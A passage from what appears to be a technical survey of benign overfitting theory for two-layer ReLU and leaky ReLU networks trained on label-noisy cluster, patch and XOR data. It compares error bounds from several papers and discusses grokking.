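Moving an input changes the network's output by at most the distance moved times the length of the weight matrix. Under strongly log-concave noise, such a function is rarely far from its average. The score for the true label is therefore negative with probability at most 2 exp(−c · (normalised margin)²) for some constant c. Substituting the result of step four gives a bound of 2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cp)). Label flips in the test data add at most η, bounding the observed-label error.

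We can check this with the one-step linear classifier. In the example with p = 10,000, its average score is 2,000 and its length is about 1,077, so the normalised margin is 1.86. For a Gaussian score, that margin gives an error of about 3%, which matches the earlier table.

The remaining claim is that the training loss goes to zero. The clean examples always outweigh the noisy ones, so moving each neuron along μ, in the direction given by the sign of its output weight, always reduces the training loss. This means the gradient cannot vanish while the average loss weight is positive, so gradient descent does not get stuck.

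### Similar rates, or clean examples first?

The loss-ratio bound implies that the losses of clean and noisy examples fall at similar rates, but *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* proves that a network fits the clean examples first and the noisy ones later. The two results don't contradict each other because they apply to different values of n·SNR². Frei and colleagues' assumption p ≥ Cn‖μ‖² keeps n·SNR² at most 1/C, while the two-stage result requires it to be above roughly 1.

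The reduced model connects the two cases. Late in training, the ratio of a noisy example's loss weight to a clean one's stops changing once both margins grow at the same speed. Setting the two speeds equal gives

g_n/g_c = (1 + 2(1 − η)·n·SNR²) / (1 + 2η·n·SNR²).

For η = 0.1, this ratio is 1.16 when n·SNR² = 0.1, 2.3 when n·SNR² = 1, and 7.4 when n·SNR² = 20. So when the signal is weak relative to the individual noise, a wrong label is only slightly harder to fit than a correct one.

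A network can fit flipped labels from the first step even if clean examples reach zero loss sooner. George and colleagues describe a phase in which clean examples reach almost zero hinge loss, followed by one in which they stay there while the noisy examples either reach similarly low loss or stop activating the network. In the worked example with p = 10,000, the average margin after one step is 12,000 for clean examples and 8,000 for noisy ones, up to a common factor. Both are positive, so the classifier already fits typical examples of both kinds. If this linear unit kept growing in the same direction, a typical noisy example would have margin 0.67 when a typical clean one reached margin 1, where the hinge loss is zero.

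### From the linear result to the network

Chatterji and Long proved their version of the theorem for the maximum-margin linear classifier, on almost the same data and under the same conditions on n, p and ‖μ‖. Their bound on the observed-label error is

η + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/p).

It lacks the factor n in the exponent because the proof bounds the length of a sum of gradients by the sum of their lengths, without using that the gradients are nearly perpendicular. For n = 100 and p = 1,000,000, this bound becomes informative when ‖μ‖² is well above 1,000, and the later bound when ‖μ‖² is well above 100, up to constants. The difference comes from the proofs, since the KKT paper later obtained the factor n for linear classifiers too.

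Chatterji and Long also simulated the classifier on 100 examples with binary inputs. The first 100 coordinates each agreed with the true label 70% of the time, the others were random, and 5% of the labels were wrong. The classifier fitted all the training labels in each of 500 repetitions. As they added random coordinates, up to a total of 3,000 dimensions, the test error first fell and then rose. Extra dimensions let the classifier fit the wrong labels with less effect on its other predictions, but they also make the signal harder to find.

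### Is the trained network just a linear classifier?

The network theorem arguably adds little to the linear one if training ends at a linear decision boundary. This provably happens for leaky ReLU networks on nearly orthogonal inputs, in the limit of very small steps and very long training. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, show that it happens because neurons whose output weights have the same sign converge to the same direction and length, relative to the overall size of the weights.

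Call the two limiting weight vectors v and u, and suppose that there are equally many neurons of each sign. The output is then a positive multiple of

φ(⟨v, x⟩) − φ(⟨u, x⟩).

Because φ is strictly increasing, this is positive exactly when ⟨v − u, x⟩ is positive. The nonlinear output therefore has a linear boundary.

This result does not cover the network in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, because its proof requires an unsmoothed activation. But the paper that proves the result also shows that, with a smoothed activation, one gradient step already reduces the stable rank of the weight matrix to a constant. The stable rank is roughly the number of independent directions the neurons use. On CIFAR-10 photographs, which do not satisfy the assumptions, the stable rank of a network with 512 neurons never fell below 74 with standard starting weights. With smaller starting weights, it dropped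 to 3.25 and rose above 10 only when the network began to overfit.

The objection is fair about the final classifier, since the best rule for two opposite clusters is itself linear. The theorem shows that training a nonlinear network, whose weights move far from their starting values, still finds such a rule despite the wrong labels. It provides no evidence that wrong labels are harmless when the correct rule is nonlinear, and Frei and colleagues left that case to later work.

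### Extending the theorem to ReLU

Xu and Gu (2023), in *Benign overfitting of non-smooth neural networks beyond lazy training*, call the smoothed leaky ReLU setting "semi-linear", because equal changes in a neuron's input always produce comparable changes in its output. They require neither smoothing nor a leak. Their activation only has to be nondecreasing, with a slope of at most 1 everywhere and at least some positive constant for positive inputs, so the ordinary ReLU qualifies.

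An inactive ReLU neuron gets no gradient, so training could never fit an example on which every neuron was inactive. Xu and Gu rule this out by showing that each example initially activates a constant fraction of the neurons whose output weight has the sign of its observed label, and that these neurons stay active on that example throughout training.

The first of these steps requires a minimum width, which the leaky case did not. The probability that a random neuron has the right sign and is active on a given example is about 1/4. Among 100 examples, the expected number with no such neuron is about 0.3 when the network has 20 neurons and about 0.001 when it has 40. The theorem therefore requires the width m to be at least a constant times log(n/δ).

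The error on new inputs is also harder to bound without the leak. A bound on each neuron's change in a single step has to allow for the training example whose noise overlaps most with the new input, which requires ‖μ‖⁴ to be larger than about p. Xu and Gu instead bound the total change since the start of training, in which the overlaps with all n examples partly cancel. This lowers the requirement to ‖μ‖⁴ larger than p/n, up to logarithms, which is the best possible order.

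Their bound on the error against true labels is exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cp)), the same form as before. Their bound on training time is better, because the number of steps needed to reach a loss of ε grows like 1/ε rather than 1/ε². At ε = 0.005, this lowers the bound by a factor of 200, ignoring constants.

The proof also shows that when the trained network receives a typical new input, all neurons whose output weight has the sign of the input's true label are active and the rest are inactive. Even with an ordinary ReLU, the network therefore applies nearly the same linear function to typical inputs from the same cluster.

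## Where harmless fitting ends

A network that fits every label can still predict badly if the signal is too weak to find or if there are too few dimensions for each wrong label. In the first case, predictions are poor even when all the labels are correct. In the second, the wrong labels cause the poor predictions, and a stronger signal does not help.

### A signal too weak to find

Kou and colleagues proved results on both sides of the first limit. Their ReLU network in the patch model fits every training label in either case, provided that p is at least a large constant times n‖μ‖² and n², up to logarithms, and that η is below a small constant. For noise of variance 1 and fixed constants C₁, C₂ and C₃, its error against observed labels is

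at most η + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂p)) if n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁p

at least η + 0.1 if n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃p.

If the noise has variance σ² per coordinate, σ⁴p replaces p. Both bounds still hold after much longer training, up to any fixed polynomial in n, p, m and the inverse of the target loss, so training longer within that limit does not change whether the network generalises well.

The transition that Kou and colleagues call sharp is sharp only on a scale of orders of magnitude. The theorem does not cover the range between C₃p and C₁p, where the error changes smoothly. In the one-step formula for well-separated clusters, the error against true labels falls from 11% to 0.1% as n grows about sixfold.

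In the patch model, the data contain enough information to find the signal even below the threshold, where gradient descent on this network fails. Every input contains an exact copy of μ or −μ, so comparing the patches of two inputs would be enough to find the signal, but gradient descent does not use this repetition. In the ordinary cluster model, each input's own noise obscures the signal, and Giraud and Verzelen's lower bound applies to every method.

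### Why the memorised noise wins

On a new input with patches ỹμ and z, the network's output is the sum of a signal part and a noise part. The network fits each training label mainly through that example's own noise, so the noise coefficients are at least of constant order. The signal coefficients are about SNR² times the sum of n noise coefficients, so they are of order n‖μ‖²/p.

The memorised part of a neuron is a sum of about n nearly perpendicular vectors, each of length about 1/√p. Its length is therefore about √(n/p), and its inner product with a fresh z is typically about the same size. Dividing the signal part by the noise part gives ‖μ‖²√(n/p), and the square of this ratio is n‖μ‖⁴/p.

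When the ratio is small, the noise part usually determines the sign of the output. Since z is independent of the true label, the prediction is then wrong half the time. One must still prove that the noise part is large on many inputs, because the positive and negative neurons might cancel.

Kou and colleagues rule this out with a small shift. Let T be the size at which the noise part outweighs the signal part. They find a fixed vector v, of length at most 0.06, such that adding v to both z and −z raises the noise part by at least 4T in total. The vector v can point along the sum of the noise vectors of the examples labelled +1, because each ReLU neuron is active on either z or −z and so responds to the shift in at least one of the two cases.

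The noise part is therefore at least T in size at one or more of the four points z, −z, z + v and −z + v, so the probabilities of this happening at each point add up to at least 1. These probabilities are nearly equal, because z has standard deviation 1 in every direction and a shift of 0.06 changes any probability by at most 0.03. Each is therefore at least 0.22. Half of the inputs where the noise part is this large are misclassified, so the error against true labels is at least 11%.

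### A steeper activation

Cao and colleagues found a different threshold in the same kind of patch model. Their activation is max(0, u)^q with q > 2, and none of their labels are flipped. Up to logarithmic factors, there are two cases:

- If n·SNR^q is above 1, the network learns the signal, and its noise coefficients stay about as small as its initial outputs. When the training loss reaches ε, the test loss is at most 6ε + exp(−n²).
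- If n·SNR^q is below 1, the network memorises the noise, and its signal coefficients stay near their starting size. The training loss still goes to zero, but the test loss stays of constant order.

Because the activation is steep, a neuron's inner product u with a patch grows at a rate proportional to u^(q−1), so it stays small for a long time and then grows rapidly. Up to a common factor, this takes time 1/‖μ‖^q for the signal and n/p^(q/2) for an example's noise. The ratio of the noise time to the signal time is therefore n·SNR^q. Whichever of the two grows faster fits the labels, after which the loss weights shrink and the other hardly grows.

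With an ordinary ReLU, the signal and noise coefficients both grow from the first step, and in Kou and colleagues' setting their ratio stays nearly fixed. A small signal coefficient can therefore determine the prediction on new inputs, even when the network fits the training data mostly by memorising noise. As a result, a much weaker signal is enough. For n = 100, p = 10¹² and q = 3, the threshold for ‖μ‖² is about 5 × 10¹⁰ with the steep activation and about 10⁵ with the ReLU, ignoring constants and logarithms.

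Cao and colleagues write that flipped labels would not change their main message. But their positive result would need a different form, because a network in this model can fit a flipped label only through the example's noise patch, so the noise coefficients could not all stay small. Without flipped labels, the result shows when a network learns the signal rather than memorising noise, but not whether memorising wrong labels is harmless.

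### The classifier at the end of training

Another approach studies the limiting classifier directly instead of following the training steps. Once gradient descent with very small steps on the logistic loss has fitted every example, the weights grow without bound, but their direction converges.

The limiting direction is related to margin maximisation, the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. It satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for this problem, which are:

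1. Every margin is at least 1.
2. The weights are a sum of the gradients y_i∇f(x_i), each multiplied by a number λ_i that is zero or positive.
3. λ_i is zero for every example whose margin is above 1.

Only examples with a margin of exactly 1 can contribute to the weights. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the output is x_i, so w = Σ λ_i y_i x_i, and the KKT conditions hold only for the maximum-margin classifier. For a network, the conditions are weaker, and a point that satisfies them may not even be a local optimum.

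These conditions explain why the examples have nearly equal weights when the inputs are nearly orthogonal, the earlier result of Frei and colleagues in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*. If the inputs were exactly orthogonal, the margin of example k would be λ_k‖x_k‖², because all other terms would vanish. The first condition makes this at least 1, so λ_k cannot be zero. The third condition then makes the margin exactly 1, so λ_k = 1/‖x_k‖². Since all inputs have nearly the same length in high dimension, all examples get nearly the same weight.

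Small overlaps change this only slightly. Suppose that all inputs have the same length, and let κ be their squared length divided by n times the largest overlap between any two of them. Consider the example with the largest λ. The others can cancel at most a fraction 1/κ of its own contribution to its margin, so if its λ were much above 1/‖x‖², its margin would exceed 1 and its λ would have to be zero. In the other direction, the rest of the training set can supply at most 1/(κ − 1) of the margin that an example needs, and the example must supply the remainder itself. Together these bounds give

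largest λ / smallest λ ≤ κ/(κ − 2).

At κ = 10 the ratio is at most 1.25. The clean examples then outweigh the noisy ones as long as fewer than 44% of the labels are wrong, by the condition η < 1/(1 + τ) from the one-step calculation.

The argument extends to leaky ReLU networks of any width and with any starting weights, but it requires κ ≥ 3/s³, where s is the slope for negative inputs. Meeting this condition takes very high-dimensional inputs. With n = 100 there are 4,950 pairs of inputs, and the largest overlap is typically about 3.8√p. The linear classifier needs only κ = 3, which requires about 1.3 million dimensions. A network with s = 0.5 needs κ = 24, which requires more than 80 million.

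### Why the average is benign

A nearly equal weighting of the y_i x_i gives almost the same classifier as a single gradient step, so it is harmless for the same reasons. Frei and colleagues prove that such a classifier fits every label and predicts almost optimally, and they do so for any number K of nearly perpendicular clusters. With equally likely clusters, the error against observed labels is at most

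η + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(CK²p)),

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the shortest centre. The factor K² appears because only n/K examples contribute each centre, while the noise of all n examples is still in the sum. The score on a new input is therefore about (n/K)‖μ‖² and its random part about √(np). Ten clusters need roughly 25 times as many examples as two for the same bound.

The theorem still assumes that p exceeds a large constant times n‖μ‖² and n² log n. It improves on the earlier proof for smoothed leaky ReLU networks by giving an explicit limit on the noise rate, but it describes only the end of training, not how long the network takes to get there.

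Frei and colleagues also study data without clusters. The inputs are Gaussian, with variance p^r in the first coordinate and 1 in the others, and the true label is the sign of the first coordinate. Fitting is harmless for r between 1/2 and 1 if p is at least n^(1/(1−r)), up to logarithmic factors. A larger r makes the signal clearer but flipped labels harder to fit, so the required p grows.

The excess error is at most of order p^((1−2r)/2), again ignoring logarithmic factors. For r = 0.75, n = 100 and p = 10⁸, that expression is 1%. The bound shrinks much more slowly than in the cluster model because many inputs lie close to the boundary, where a small error in the learned direction changes their predicted label.

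### When training never fits the flipped labels

George and colleagues proved three outcomes for ReLU networks trained with the hinge loss on two clusters. The outcome depends on ν, the signal's share of an input's squared length. The network never fits the noisy examples when ν is above roughly 1/n, fits them harmlessly when ν is between roughly 1/√p and 1/n, and fits them harmfully when ν is below roughly 1/√(np). In the first two cases, the error against true labels is at most exp(−cpν²).

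The result on harmful overfitting holds for any number of flipped labels, including none, so the weak signal causes the harm. A perfect classifier exists even with a signal this weak, because the noise in this data model is exactly perpendicular to μ.

A strong signal can leave noisy examples unfitted. Soon after training starts, it makes the positive neurons active only on the cluster at μ and the negative neurons active only on the cluster at −μ. To fit a noisy example near μ with the observed label −1, the network must give it a negative output. Only negative neurons could do this, and all of them are inactive on the example. The example's own updates can only weaken the positive neurons' response to it, until they are inactive on it too and it no longer contributes to training.

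With a weaker signal, each noisy example keeps at least one active neuron of the matching sign, which George and colleagues call a carrier. Updates from clean examples could make the carrier inactive on its noisy example, so the proof has to include a count of these updates. Once clean examples reach a margin of 1, they cause updates only occasionally, and these are spread over most of the neurons, so no carrier receives enough of them to become inactive on its example.

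The theorem about unfitted labels also requires ν to be below roughly 1/(ηn). This limit comes from the proof technique, and George and colleagues conjecture that it can be relaxed.

### Too few dimensions for each wrong label

The hinge loss alone does not prevent a network from fitting flipped labels. According to *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*, gradient descent on the hinge loss trains a leaky ReLU network to fit every label whenever a linear classifier could, however strong the signal is. A leaky neuron always passes on some gradient, so an example keeps affecting training until its label is fitted. With an ordinary ReLU, an example that activates no neuron would have no gradient even under the logistic loss. George and colleagues' result, in which flipped labels stay unfitted, therefore depends on the flat part of the ReLU.

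As mentioned earlier, this paper requires only p ≥ Cn. Noise vectors then overlap noticeably, but no combination of them is much longer or shorter than it would be if they were orthogonal, and the proof needs only that. If η is at most a constant times s² and ν is at least a constant times 1/(ηn), the error against true labels is at most

exp(−C s² p/(ηn)).

When enough labels are flipped, the error is also at least exp(−C′p/(sηn)), so the number of dimensions per wrong label, p/(ηn), controls the error. Neither bound includes the signal strength.

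The reason is easiest to see for a linear classifier on inputs of length 1. Fitting every label through individual noise takes a classifier whose squared length is of order n. A shorter classifier fits the clean examples through the signal, which adds 1/ν to the squared length, and uses individual noise only for the ηn wrong labels, which adds order ηn. Gradient descent ends at a classifier whose squared length is within a constant factor of the smallest that fits every label. It must therefore use the signal, since fitting all the clean examples without it would make the classifier too long.

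The memorised part of the classifier has length at most of order √(ηn). A fresh noise vector overlaps with it by about √(ηn/p), while the signal contributes a score of constant order, so the squared ratio of signal score to noise overlap is p/(ηn). A stronger signal reduces the 1/ν term, but the ηn term from the wrong labels remains.

This theorem requires ‖μ‖² to be at least of order p/(ηn), so it applies on the strong-signal side of the threshold p = n‖μ‖², where the network fits flipped labels only later in training. Earlier theorems on harmless fitting in the cluster model mostly covered the other side. In the reduced model of training, the error for very strong signals also depends only on η and p/n.

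If p/n and η stay fixed while n grows, the error does not go to zero. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, proved this for the maximum-margin linear classifier on Gaussian clusters with ‖μ‖ at least of order √(log n). Its error against true labels is at least the smaller of 2.3% and

(ηn/(cp)) · exp(−cp/(ηn)).

With correct labels, the error of the same classifier falls as a negative power of n. The wrong labels therefore cause all of the error that persists as n grows, unlike in the weak-signal case.

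A constant error can still be tiny. In the strong-signal limit of the reduced model, η = 0.1 and p = 10n give an error of about 1 in 80,000, although the model is only a rough guide when p is this close to n. The error is much larger at high noise rates. Wen and colleagues simulated a linear classifier with ‖μ‖ = 40 and 40% of the labels flipped, and consistently found excess error, even though theory predicts harmless fitting when p is much larger than n. At this noise rate, the reduced model's formula gives an error of 1% only when p reaches about 130n.

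The moderate-dimension theorem also shows that if ‖μ‖² is below a constant times s³, the network fits every training label but its test error is at least 1/8. When p is much larger than n, a wide range of signal strengths lies between the harmless and harmful cases. That range includes the threshold √(p/n) that Kou and colleagues found for the patch model.

### Tempered overfitting in low dimension

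The 2022 paper *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, which coined the term "tempered overfitting", classifies models that fit every training label by the error they approach as the training set grows. The error against true labels goes to zero in the benign case, to 1/2 in the catastrophic case and to something in between in the tempered case. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is tempered because its error tends to η. The lower bounds of 1/8 and 11% in the theorems above do not distinguish tempered from catastrophic overfitting.

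Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that whether overfitting is tempered or benign can depend on the input dimension. Their data have no clusters. The true label is always +1 and a fraction η of the training labels are −1, roughly as they would be within a single cluster. Each neuron also has a bias, a trainable constant added to its inner product before the ReLU.

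In one dimension, with n training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a fraction η of the labels wrong, the test error lies between cη and Cη for large n, where c and C are constants. This holds for every network that is a local optimum of margin maximisation, whatever its width. When a wrong label lies between two correct ones, the output is −1 at the mislabelled point and +1 at its neighbours, with straight lines in between, so it changes sign halfway across each gap. The network therefore misclassifies half of the gap on either side, which is about 1/n of the whole interval. There are ηn wrong labels, so the misclassified share is about η in total. More data shrinks the gaps but adds wrong labels in proportion, so this share stays about the same.

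If the network satisfies only the KKT conditions, the proven range is much wider, from cη⁵ to C√η. The lower bound comes from runs of five consecutive wrong labels, which must contain a stretch where the output is negative.

In high dimension, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the error goes to zero if p is at least of order n², up to logarithms, and η is below a constant. The theorem assumes a KKT solution whose squared size is within a factor of order 1/√η of the smallest possible. The reason is again a comparison of solution sizes, with the biases in place of the signal. Large biases give every input the label +1, so the network has to memorise only the ηn exceptions. Without large biases it would have to memorise all the clean examples too, which would make the solution larger.

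A second theorem drops the assumption on size but requires η ≤ c/m² and p of order n⁴m⁴. This dependence on the width m is probably an artefact of the proof, because networks with 50 and 3,000 neurons gave almost the same errors in experiments.

Kornowski and colleagues obtained catastrophic overfitting by removing the biases from networks trained on data whose true label is always positive. With two neurons, one must have a negative output weight to fit a wrong label. The output can then be positive only where the other neuron is active, which is half of the sphere, so the error is at least 1/2. Wider networks without biases also have KKT solutions with an error close to 1/2, at least for exactly orthogonal inputs. These examples depend on the constant true label, which a network without biases represents poorly. The problem doesn't arise with two opposite clusters, because the best classifier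 for them needs no bias.

The evidence for dimensions in between is experimental. Kornowski and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 neurons on 500 or 2,000 examples until they fitted every label. As p increased relative to n, the error fell gradually from roughly proportional to η to nearly zero. At noise rates near 50%, the error stayed well above zero even in the highest dimension they tried.

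### The boundaries compared

The table uses noise of variance 1 and omits logarithmic factors. C is a large constant and c is a small one, and both differ between rows. Errors are measured against true labels unless marked "observed".

| Setting | Flipped labels fitted? | Test error | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch model, ReLU, logistic loss (Kou and colleagues) | Yes | At most η + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cp)), observed | n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ Cp; p ≥ Cn‖μ‖² and Cn² |
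| The same | Yes | At least η + 0.1, observed | n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ cp; p ≥ Cn‖μ‖² and Cn² |
| Patch model, activation max(0, u)^q (Cao and colleagues) | None are flipped | Test loss near zero, or of constant order | n·SNR^q above 1, or below 1 |
| K clusters, linear or leaky ReLU, limit of long training (Frei and colleagues) | Yes | At most η + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(CK²p)), observed | p ≥ Cn‖μ‖² and Cn²; η ≤ 0.49 (linear) or 0.49s² (leaky) |
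| Two clusters, ReLU, hinge loss (George and colleagues) | No | At most exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/p) | ‖μ‖² between p/n and p/(ηn); ‖μ‖⁴ ≥ Cp |
| The same | Yes | At most exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/p) | ‖μ‖² between √p and p/n |
| The same | Yes | At least 1/8 | ‖μ‖² ≤ c√(p/n); p ≥ Cn² |
| Two clusters, leaky ReLU, hinge loss (*Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*) | Yes | At most exp(−cs²p/(ηn)) | p ≥ Cn; ‖μ‖² ≥ Cp/(ηn); η ≤ cs² |
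| The same | Yes | At least 1/8 | p ≥ Cn; ‖μ‖² ≤ cs³ |
| Two clusters, linear, limit of long training (Wen and colleagues) | Yes | At least a positive constant that depends on p/(ηn) | p/n fixed and above 1; ‖μ‖² ≥ C log n |
| Constant true label, ReLU with biases (Kornowski and colleagues) | Yes | Between cη and Cη | p = 1; local optimum of margin maximisation |
| The same | Yes | Goes to zero | p ≥ Cn²; close to the smallest possible weights |

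## XOR clusters with weak signal: memorising first, generalising later

Most results on benign overfitting so far concern data that a linear rule can classify well. On XOR clusters, no linear rule beats guessing. A network trained on them can reverse the usual order of training, memorising every label, including the wrong ones, before it learns to classify new inputs.

This kind of late rise in test accuracy is called grokking. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) observed it on small datasets generated by algorithms, where test accuracy sometimes rose from chance to perfect well after the network had overfitted the training data.

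Xu and colleagues proved that a similar delay occurs on XOR clusters with flipped labels. After one gradient step, their ReLU network fits every label but still has a test error close to 50%. It generalises only some steps later.

### The theorem

The individual noise has variance 1, the output weights are fixed, and C is a large constant. The theorem makes these assumptions:

| Assumption | What the proof uses it for |
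|---|---|
| ‖μ‖² ≥ Cn^0.51 √p | Overlaps between noise vectors cannot hide a surplus of about √n examples |
| p ≥ Cn²‖μ‖² | An example's own noise outweighs the signal |
| η ≤ 1/C | Clean examples clearly outnumber noisy ones in every cluster |
| α ≤ 1/(Cnp) | Loss weights stay close to 1/2 |
| ωnm^1.5 p ≤ α‖μ‖² | The first step outweighs the random starting weights |
| m ≥ Cn^0.02 | Averages over neurons are reliable |

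From step Cn^0.01 to step √n, the network still fits every label, and its error against true labels is at most

exp(−c n^0.99 ‖μ‖⁴/p)

for some constant c. This is almost the same bound as for two clusters. The factor n^0.01 is only 1.15 for a million examples, so the network generalises after a roughly constant number of steps.

The first two assumptions together require p to be at least C⁴n^5.02, which is more than ten billion for n = 100 even if C is 1. The theorem's bound on its probability of failure also shrinks no faster than n^−0.00025, so it falls to one half only when n exceeds 10^1200. The evidence for realistic sizes therefore comes from simulations.

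In their main simulation, Xu and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 neurons on 200 examples, with p = 40,000, ‖μ‖² = 1,250 and 5% of the labels flipped. This setup violates both conditions on ‖μ‖ and p, and misses the condition on starting weights by a factor of about 200,000. The network still fitted the labels first, and its median test accuracy over 100 runs later reached 100%. Training the output weights as well gave similar results.

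### The first step produces a linear rule

As in the earlier one-step calculation, the network's output after one step is approximately a multiple of ⟨Σ y_i x_i, x⟩. Let S(ν) be the number of clean examples minus the number of noisy ones in the cluster at ν. For XOR clusters,

Σ y_i x_i = [S(μ₁) − S(−μ₁)] μ₁ − [S(μ₂) − S(−μ₂)] μ₂ + Σ y_i z_i.

Opposite clusters share a true label, so the terms in each bracket nearly cancel, leaving only chance differences in how many clean and noisy examples each cluster contains. Each bracket typically has a size of about √(n/2), whereas the coefficient of μ for two clusters is (1 − 2η)n. With the simulation's values, these are about 10 and 180 respectively.

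The individual noise terms do not cancel. In the simulation, an example's own noise adds about 40,000 to its margin, up to a common factor, and the remaining signal adds or subtracts about 12,500. One step therefore fits both clean and noisy examples. With two clusters and the same n, p, ‖μ‖ and η, the signal would subtract 225,000 from the margin of a noisy example, and one step would not fit it. Because most of the signal cancels with XOR clusters, one step fits a flipped label once p reaches about √(n/2)·‖μ‖², rather than about n‖μ‖².

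A network with a test error of 50% can still classify most of one cluster correctly and most of the opposite cluster wrongly. Suppose that S(μ₁) is 47 and S(−μ₁) is 43. A new input near μ₁ then gets an average score of 4 × 1,250 = 5,000 for its true label, with a standard deviation of about 2,800, so the rule classifies about 96% of that cluster correctly. It tends to give the opposite answer near −μ₁, where it is right only 4% of the time, so its error over the two clusters together is 50%.

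### How the neurons turn towards the centres

With a strong signal, a neuron's starting angle to μ₁ determines which cluster attracts it. Under the weak-signal theorem's assumptions, this angle changes the expected number of examples that activate the neuron by less than one, so what attracts the neuron depends instead on the noise in the individual training examples.

Suppose there are 800 correctly labelled examples, 200 in each cluster. A random neuron is active on about 100 examples from each cluster, give or take 7. If a positive neuron is active on 105 examples from the cluster at μ₁ and 95 from the one at −μ₁, and likewise on 105 at μ₂ and 95 at −μ₂, the first step moves it by 10 units along μ₁ and by −10 units along μ₂, where a unit is αa_j/(2n) times the centre. The two movements are equal in size, so the neuron is not yet more closely aligned with the correct pair of centres, ±μ₁,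 than with ±μ₂.

Two rules, which Xu and colleagues prove for this setting, govern what happens next:

- If an example's observed label matches the neuron's sign and the example activates the neuron, it keeps activating it, because each step adds more of the example's own noise to the neuron.
- If the observed label has the opposite sign, the example pushes the neuron away so strongly that the neuron is inactive on it at the next step.

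After the first step, the small component along μ₁ makes the neuron active on all 200 examples from the μ₁ cluster. Of the examples from −μ₁, only the 95 that activated it at the start still do. The net pull towards μ₁ is therefore 200 − 95 = 105 units at every later step, up from 10 at the first.

Along μ₂, by contrast, the pushes cancel by the end of the third step, when each of the 400 examples in the clusters at μ₂ and −μ₂ has pushed the neuron once. After the first step, the neuron leans slightly towards −μ₂, so it is active on the 105 examples there that have not yet pushed it away. They push it 105 units towards μ₂, and at the third step the remaining 95 examples at μ₂ push it back.

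| Steps | Component along μ₁ | Component along μ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −10 |
| 2 | 115 | 95 |
| 3 | 220 | 0 |
| 10 | 955 | 0 |

This calculation ignores the overlaps between different noise vectors, which the theorem's assumptions keep small.

Flipped labels change this only slightly. A noisy example from the cluster at μ₂ or −μ₂ has the observed label +1, so after two steps it activates most positive neurons and keeps pulling on them, which keeps its wrong label fitted. But the two clusters contain nearly the same number of noisy examples, and those in one pull in the opposite direction to those in the other. With 5% of the labels flipped, the net pull is typically four or five units per step, compared with about 100 along μ₁. The neurons can therefore align with the correct centres while still memorising wrong labels.

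The same happens to the negative neurons, with μ₁ and μ₂ swapped. For a new input near μ₁, the positive neurons that have turned towards μ₁ then determine the output.

### Why the proof stops after √n steps

The pushes cancel only if all examples have nearly equal loss weights. With two clusters, a constant bound on the ratio of loss weights was enough because the clean majority is a fixed share of all examples. For XOR clusters, the argument depends on small differences between large pushes from opposite clusters, and unequal weights could easily change those differences. Xu and colleagues therefore need the ratio to stay close to 1.

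They show that every loss weight stays within 2/n^1.5 of 1/2 for about 1/(√n·p·α) steps. At the largest step size allowed, this is C√n steps, and a step size ten times smaller would allow ten times as many. The √n limit therefore comes from the step size and the proof method, and nothing in particular has to happen to the network at that point.

The same bound shows that the theorem applies early in training. For n = 200, all outputs on the training examples are below 0.0015 in absolute value, and the average loss is at least 0.692, compared with ln 2 ≈ 0.693 at the start. The network fits the labels because every output has the same sign as its label, but almost all of the reduction in loss is still to come.

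Counting time in steps is also somewhat arbitrary. One step fits all the labels only because the step size α is large relative to the starting weights. In the earlier small-step simulation, α was 10,000 times smaller, and one step changed the outputs by only about 2% of their typical starting size. The network still fitted the labels before it generalised, so a single large step does not explain the delay.

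### How close this is to the original grokking

As in the original grokking experiments, the network first reaches perfect training accuracy with chance-level test accuracy and later reaches good test accuracy, but the delay is much shorter. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) describes the original setup as a two-layer transformer trained with weight decay, a penalty that continually shrinks the weights, and notes that grokking often takes tens or hundreds of thousands of additional steps. The XOR theorem involves only a few steps and no weight decay.

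In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute grokking to a mismatch between how the training loss and the test loss depend on the weight norm. Weight decay can then slowly move a network from large weights that fit the training data to smaller ones that also generalise. Xu and colleagues' network groks without weight decay, so grokking does not require it.

The first step is much larger than the starting weights, so it already replaces the neurons' directions. For this reason, lazy training followed by feature learning does not describe this case well either. The network behaves like a linear classifier because its neurons' contributions average out, even though the individual neurons have moved far.

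The theorem therefore gives evidence that memorisation can come before generalisation without regularisation, but it does less to explain the long delays in other tasks. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) reviews the competing accounts and concludes that there is still no unified explanation.

### The difference from strong-signal XOR

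In *Random Feature Amplification*, Frei and colleagues' network fits none of the flipped labels on the same four clusters. Xu and colleagues attribute the different outcome to signal strength. The strong-signal theorem requires ‖μ‖² to be at least C²p, while the weak-signal theorem requires it to be at most p/(Cn²).

Neither theorem covers values of ‖μ‖² between p/n² and p. The simulation of Xu and colleagues lies in this range, with ‖μ‖² = 1,250, p/n² = 1 and p = 40,000, and it behaved like the weak-signal case. With ten times as many examples, the median test accuracy stayed near 90%, even when training ran for more than ten times as many steps. More data can thus make the outcome worse in this range.

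### Training to low loss in the patch model

Meng, Zou and Cao (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*, proved a result about much later training, but in the patch model. One patch contains μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ or −μ₂, and the other contains individual noise perpendicular to all of them. They assume that η is below a small constant and that p is at least of order n² and n‖μ‖², up to logarithms. Once the training loss has fallen below a chosen small value, the error against observed labels is

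at most η + exp(−C₂n‖μ‖⁴/p) if n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁p

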